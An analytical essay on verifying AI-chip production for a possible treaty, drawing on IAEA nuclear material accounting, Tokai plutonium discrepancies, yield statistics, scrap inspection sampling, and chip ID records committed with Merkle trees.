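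If measurement errors follow a bell curve and the inspector looks only for losses, a false-alarm probability of 5 percent puts the threshold at 1.645σ. A diversion of exactly that size has a 50 percent chance of detection, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the diversion must be 3.29σ, twice the threshold.

Kuperman and colleagues apply these probabilities to a large plant that extracts plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, with a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect from its accounts is 246 kg, which implies a σ of about 75 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb and calls this a significant quantity. Diverting 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 to about 6 percent.

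The IAEA's advisers had recommended a much higher chance of detecting a single significant quantity, at least 90 to 95 percent. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency accepted the advisers' 1977 figures as provisional guidelines, not requirements. Kuperman and colleagues say it then adopted a looser goal, based on what its instruments could achieve. Negotiators of a chip treaty could make the same mistake if they based the tolerance on what is convenient to measure rather than on how many missing chips would be dangerous.

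A reprocessing plant at Tokai, Japan, had one of the larger documented discrepancies. By September 2002, 206 kg of plutonium was missing on paper, enough for about 25 bombs. Reactor operators had used a computer model to estimate the plutonium in the fuel they sent, and the plant had measured it after dissolving the fuel. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) puts the plant's total output since 1977 at 6.9 tonnes, so the gap was about 3 percent of output.

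Japan's science ministry, MEXT, explained most of the plutonium missing from the Tokai reprocessing plant in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003). About 106 kg had flowed into waste tanks without passing through the tank where the plant measured its plutonium. Another 29 kg had decayed, and 12 kg was stuck to discarded fuel cladding. That left 59 kg, enough for seven bombs. This was about 0.9 percent of the plutonium processed, which the ministry considered reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation.

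The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any of the material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The agency's waste samples had disagreed with the operator's figures by 1998, five years before Japan finished correcting the accounts. The computer model at Tokai, like an assumed yield in a chip count, used a calculation in place of a measurement, and an error in such a calculation looks like missing material.

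### Why dies are different

Inspectors have to weigh or sample plutonium in a pipe, but they can count dies. The IAEA already makes this distinction. In areas where a plant handles only separate items, MUF should be zero, and inspectors should investigate any other result. Once a fab has printed a wafer, the number of die sites is fixed, so an inspector could use a similar equation:

dies unaccounted for = die sites − dies shipped − dies scrapped − dies in storage

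Yield does not appear in this equation, so if the inspector can count the scrap, it makes no difference whether 10 percent or 50 percent of the dies failed. Yield matters only when the inspector has to estimate the scrap.

Other differences make the chip inspector's job harder. Plutonium emits radiation, so the IAEA can put detectors at a plant's exits, but silicon emits none that a detector could pick up. An 814 mm² die weighs about 1.5 grams at full wafer thickness, so 10,000 of them would weigh only 15 kg. A working die also looks the same as a failed one. To tell them apart, an inspector would need a test program that the manufacturer or its customer probably wrote, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure plutonium with the agency's own instruments.

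### Three levels of access

A batch of 10,000 finished wafers, with 63 sites each for the 814 mm² example die, has 630,000 die sites. If the wafer count and the number of sites per wafer are exact, and the inspector's best estimate of die yield is 82 percent, the inspector would expect 516,600 good dies.

An inspector who can only count wafers has to guess the yield. The earlier harvesting examples gave yields from about 72 to 92 percent, depending on how much of the die can tolerate defects. An honest fab could therefore make between 453,600 and 579,600 good dies. To avoid accusing an honest fab, the inspector would have to accept a shortfall of 63,000 dies, or 12 percent. That range assumes a defect density of 0.1 per cm², so an inspector who did not know the density would need a wider one.

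A dishonest fab could take more dies than the tolerance. If its true yield was 92 percent, it could report 72 percent and keep 126,000 dies without triggering an alarm. Similarly, the loss that nuclear inspectors can reliably detect is twice the alarm threshold, because error in the estimate can hide an additional loss as large as the threshold.

If the inspector can audit the yield to within one percentage point, the tolerance falls to 6,300 dies. Complete test records from about 130 of the 400 lots, each of 25 wafers, would give the average yield to that precision with 95 percent confidence. This assumes that yield varies between lots with a standard deviation of seven percentage points, roughly what the earlier examples of shared faults implied. The inspector has to choose the lots at random, because the fab could otherwise pick its worst ones. The tolerance needs no extra allowance for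 chance variation in total output, since the audit estimates the yield that these particular wafers had.

If every die has a test record and witnesses watch the disposal of scrap, the inspector no longer has to estimate yield. The remaining differences would come from mistakes, such as a miscounted tray or a broken die that a worker throws away without recording it. If these errors amount to 0.1 percent of the good dies, an invented but plausible figure, the tolerance is about 500 dies. Overcounts and undercounts would partly cancel, but unrecorded breakages always lower the count.

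| Access | Assumption | Tolerance around 516,600 dies |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer counts only | Die yield between 72 and 92% | ±63,000 (12%) |
| Audited yield | Die yield between 81 and 83% | ±6,300 (1.2%) |
| Die-by-die records and witnessed scrap | Errors of 0.1% | about ±500 (0.1%) |

The last level would need inspectors or their equipment in the fab all the time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* includes suitable measures in a hypothetical scheme: regular accounts of AI chips, continuous monitoring of the exits, and inspections for tampering and diversion.

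### From dies to a year's accelerators

If each accelerator contains one compute die, as the H100 does, and 93 percent of assembled packages pass every later test, the 516,600 good dies would make about 480,000 accelerators.

An inspector with just wafer counts might know only that 90 to 96 percent of packages work. Combining the extremes of both yields gives a tolerance of about 74,000 accelerators, or 15 percent. If audits establish both yields to within one percentage point, the tolerance falls to about 11,000, or 2.3 percent. If the records at each stage have errors of 0.1 percent, it falls to about 1,000.

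The next table scales these results up. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Making them would take roughly 40,000 wafers at these yields. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 380,000 advanced wafers in 2025. For simplicity, the table treats all of these as wafers of the example die, though many carried other designs.

| Access | 10,000 wafers | 40,000 wafers | 380,000 wafers |
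|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer counts only | ±74,000 | ±300,000 | ±2.8 million |
| Audited yields | ±11,000 | ±44,000 | ±420,000 |
| Die-by-die records and witnessed scrap | ±1,000 | ±4,000 | ±37,000 |

These figures assume the worst case, in which every error runs in the same direction all year. If the inspector audited each batch of 10,000 wafers separately and the errors in the 38 audits were independent, the tolerance for the year would be about 68,000 accelerators instead of 420,000. But a fab that always understated its yield, or a flaw in a shared test program, would bias all 38 audits in the same direction.

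The importance of a missing chip depends partly on whether inspectors could find it later. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because such large cooling equipment is unusual on a small building. The cooling for a data centre a tenth of that size looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container. A production count would be most useful if it could detect losses of fewer than 10,000 chips, since satellites might miss the buildings that housed them.

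For 10,000 wafers, an inspector who has only wafer counts would have to accept a mismatch large enough to fill seven facilities of 10,000 chips each, or many smaller ones. Audited yields would reduce the mismatch to one such facility, and die-by-die records to a tenth of one. Greenblatt guesses that intelligence agencies could estimate a country's chips to within 5 percent. If that held for production, it would allow a discrepancy of about 24,000 accelerators, enough to fill two of these facilities.

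At 2025 production levels, even die-by-die records would leave enough chips unexplained to equip nearly four such facilities. To bring the annual tolerance below 10,000 accelerators, the combined error would have to be about 0.05 percent, or one accelerator in every 1,800. No single percentage tolerance is right for every year, because as production grows, the records have to become more accurate to keep the number of unexplained chips from rising.

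The threshold of 10,000 is uncertain. It comes from one analysis of satellite images, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. It also assumes nobody is hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if there were deliberate concealment, inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which makes an accurate production count more important.

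Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that if inspectors track all new chips, they need to search for hidden facilities only once, when an agreement begins. This depends on how large a mismatch inspectors tolerate, because a fab that can lose 74,000 accelerators from every 10,000 wafers without raising an alarm can keep supplying hidden facilities for years.

### How much of the mismatch is unavoidable

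Some dies will always fail, but a failed die is still a piece of silicon, and the manufacturer normally knows which test it failed.

*The D0 Silicon Microstrip Tracker* (2010) gives a simple example of such a ledger, for chips in a particle detector. (D0 here is the name of the experiment, not a defect density.) The team tested 155 wafers with 148 usable dies each, or 22,940 dies. Digital tests eliminated 5,347 of them, and analog and other tests another 2,892. The team lost 713 more when it cut up the wafers and checked for damage, partly because two wafers broke. That left 13,988 chips fit to use. The team had lost 39 percent of the dies and could assign every loss to a step.

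The ledger also omits 51 of the project's 206 wafers. Those 51 wafers, with 7,548 die sites, never went through the tests. An inspector would want to examine this gap, because a complete account would need an entry for them.

Good records would therefore justify a small tolerance if inspectors could trust them, but the manufacturer writes them. The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) for cases where an operator removes material without falsifying the records and relies on measurement uncertainty to hide the loss. A fab could do something similar if inspectors saw only its wafer counts. Better records would prevent this, but the fab could still falsify them.

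Recording good dies as scrap would be the obvious way for a fab to hide them. The IAEA calls unverified entries for waste and discards "MUF tuners", because an operator can use them to set MUF (material unaccounted for) to any value. The fab's books would then balance, so a discrepancy of zero is reassuring only if someone has checked the scrap.

The simplest check is to count the rejected dies and watch a machine crush them, so that it wouldn't matter if some of them worked. The fab might hand over blanks or old scrap in place of the rejects, just as a nuclear operator might substitute dummy fuel, so inspectors would also have to watch the saw that cuts the wafers or match the dies to their original positions on the wafers. Manufacturers may also want to keep some rejects to find out why they failed or to sell them as lower-grade products.

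Inspectors could retest a random sample of any rejects that the fab keeps. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar check on finished chips, in which inspectors confirm that a few randomly chosen ones match the approved design. The IAEA's formula for the size of a sample is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. In the example, 18 percent of the die sites, or 113,400 dies, are scrap. If 1,000 of those are working dies that the fab has deliberately mislabelled, a sample of 261 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one.

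Finding one working die in the scrap would prove fraud only if honest scrap never contained any. At the 2 percent over-rejection rate assumed earlier, honest scrap would contain about 10,500 working dies in this case. The inspector would therefore have to show that the sample contained more working dies than over-rejection would explain, which takes far more testing.

| Mislabelled working dies | Sample needed if honest scrap contains no working dies | Sample needed if it contains about 10,500 |
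|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27 | about 120 |
| 1,000 | 261 | about 8,900 |
| 100 | 2,582 | about 101,000 |

All these samples give a 90 percent chance of detection. Those in the last column also allow a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and assume, optimistically, that the inspector knows exactly how often honest testing wrongly rejects a die. The retest would also have to be accurate. Retesting is a cheap way to catch a large fraud, but witnessed destruction works better against small ones.

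Inspectors could also track yield over time. Suppose a fab has a steady yield of 82 percent and then starts taking 0.5 percent of the die sites from each lot. With the same seven-point variation between lots, the inspector would need about 2,100 lots, or 53,000 wafers, to have a 95 percent chance of noticing the drop and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. By then the fab would have taken about 16,700 dies.

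Since real yields tend to rise, a fab could hide stolen dies by reporting slightly slower improvement. If it stole dies from a product's first wafer onward, its reported yield would show no drop. So tracking yield over time is weakest during a production ramp, when the inspector has no history to compare with and managers can most easily blame missing dies on early production problems. The inspector can avoid this weakness by counting the scrapped dies instead of relying on past yields.

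Accounting can also take a long time to reveal a loss. At the THORP reprocessing plant in England, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Kuperman and colleagues report that the operator's accounting staff noticed the discrepancy before any safety detector registered the leak, but only after eight months. In that time, someone could package and install stolen dies.

Inspectors also need the operator's cooperation to resolve a discrepancy. At another plant in Tokai, which made plutonium fuel, 69 kg of plutonium was missing on paper by 1994. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed work chambers and remove the plutonium stuck inside, but the operator refused until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public. Cleaning out and replacing the equipment cost $100 million and reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg by late 1996. Stopping an advanced fab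 to look for missing dies would also be expensive, so a treaty would need to settle in advance when inspectors could demand it.

Secrecy may be a greater obstacle than measurement. In 2004 Brazil hid much of a uranium enrichment plant behind walls and covers to protect its technology, though it later agreed to let inspectors visit. Chipmakers may also resist, because die-by-die records would reveal their yields in detail. In the 10,000-wafer example, the same unavoidable failures would require an inspector to accept a mismatch of 12 percent or 0.1 percent, depending on what the fab lets the inspector see.

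### Chip identities and committed records

Die-by-die records are easier to check if every die has a unique ID. Many chips have an electronic chip ID, a number that the manufacturer burns into tiny fuses during wafer test. It typically identifies the lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer, as Naci Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. An inspector can read the number from an accelerator in a data centre through test contacts on the circuit board, without opening the package, and trace the die to its original position on a specific wafer.

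The number is hard to forge because each fuse can change only once. A smuggler could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but a corrupted number would be a reason for suspicion. To write a new number of their choice, the smuggler would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with an ion beam.

Cankaya argues that TSMC almost certainly keeps a record of the IDs on all the AI chips it has made. Cankaya infers this from how useful such records are for tracing faults, and TSMC has not confirmed it. Cankaya worries that an employee working with smugglers could erase entries, and notes that Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025 over the alleged theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets. To protect the record, Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it.

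The fingerprint would come from a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of characters that changes if the data changes even slightly. To build a Merkle tree, a computer hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one string, the root, remains. TSMC would publish a new root each time it added a batch of IDs. The root would not reveal the IDs, and TSMC would not have to disclose the size of the batch, so outsiders could not calculate yield from the root.

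If a dispute arose years later, TSMC could show the full list to inspectors with security clearance, who would recalculate the root. If anyone had deleted or changed an entry, their result would not match the published root. TSMC could also prove that a particular chip was on the list without revealing the rest. For a list of 20 million chips, it would need to disclose only about 25 hashes.

A matching root proves that nobody has altered the list since TSMC published the fingerprint, but not that the list was complete or true at the time. A fab could omit an entire lot, or record a working die as scrap, and still publish a valid root. Cankaya considers this threat somewhat contrived, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, without any whistleblower noticing. That reply is fair for chips that TSMC has already made, but weaker for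 chips made under a production cap, or while governments are negotiating one, because there is then an obvious reason to hide some.

The list also does not give a chip's location or owner, which Cankaya calls the harder question. In one approach, which Cankaya attributes to Zhang and Guin, each company in the supply chain adds a digital signature when it passes a chip on. If the companies signed honestly, the most recent signature would identify who last had a missing chip.

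The list would help with reconciliation only if it included every die site and its test result, not just the IDs of the chips TSMC shipped. Dies too damaged to store a number could be listed by wafer and position. If police then seized an accelerator whose ID matched a site the fab had recorded as scrap, they would have strong evidence of a false entry, which the fab could not go back and correct. With only a list of shipped chips, they would know that the accelerator was undeclared, but not how the fab had explained its absence.

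Undeclared chips would also be risky to use in a data centre that inspectors visit. If 10,000 of them were mixed at random with 470,000 declared ones, reading 111 IDs would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. Their owner would be safer keeping them in a hidden building, where inspectors would have no IDs to read. Fingerprints from TSMC would not account for dies from SMIC, which would have to commit to its own records.
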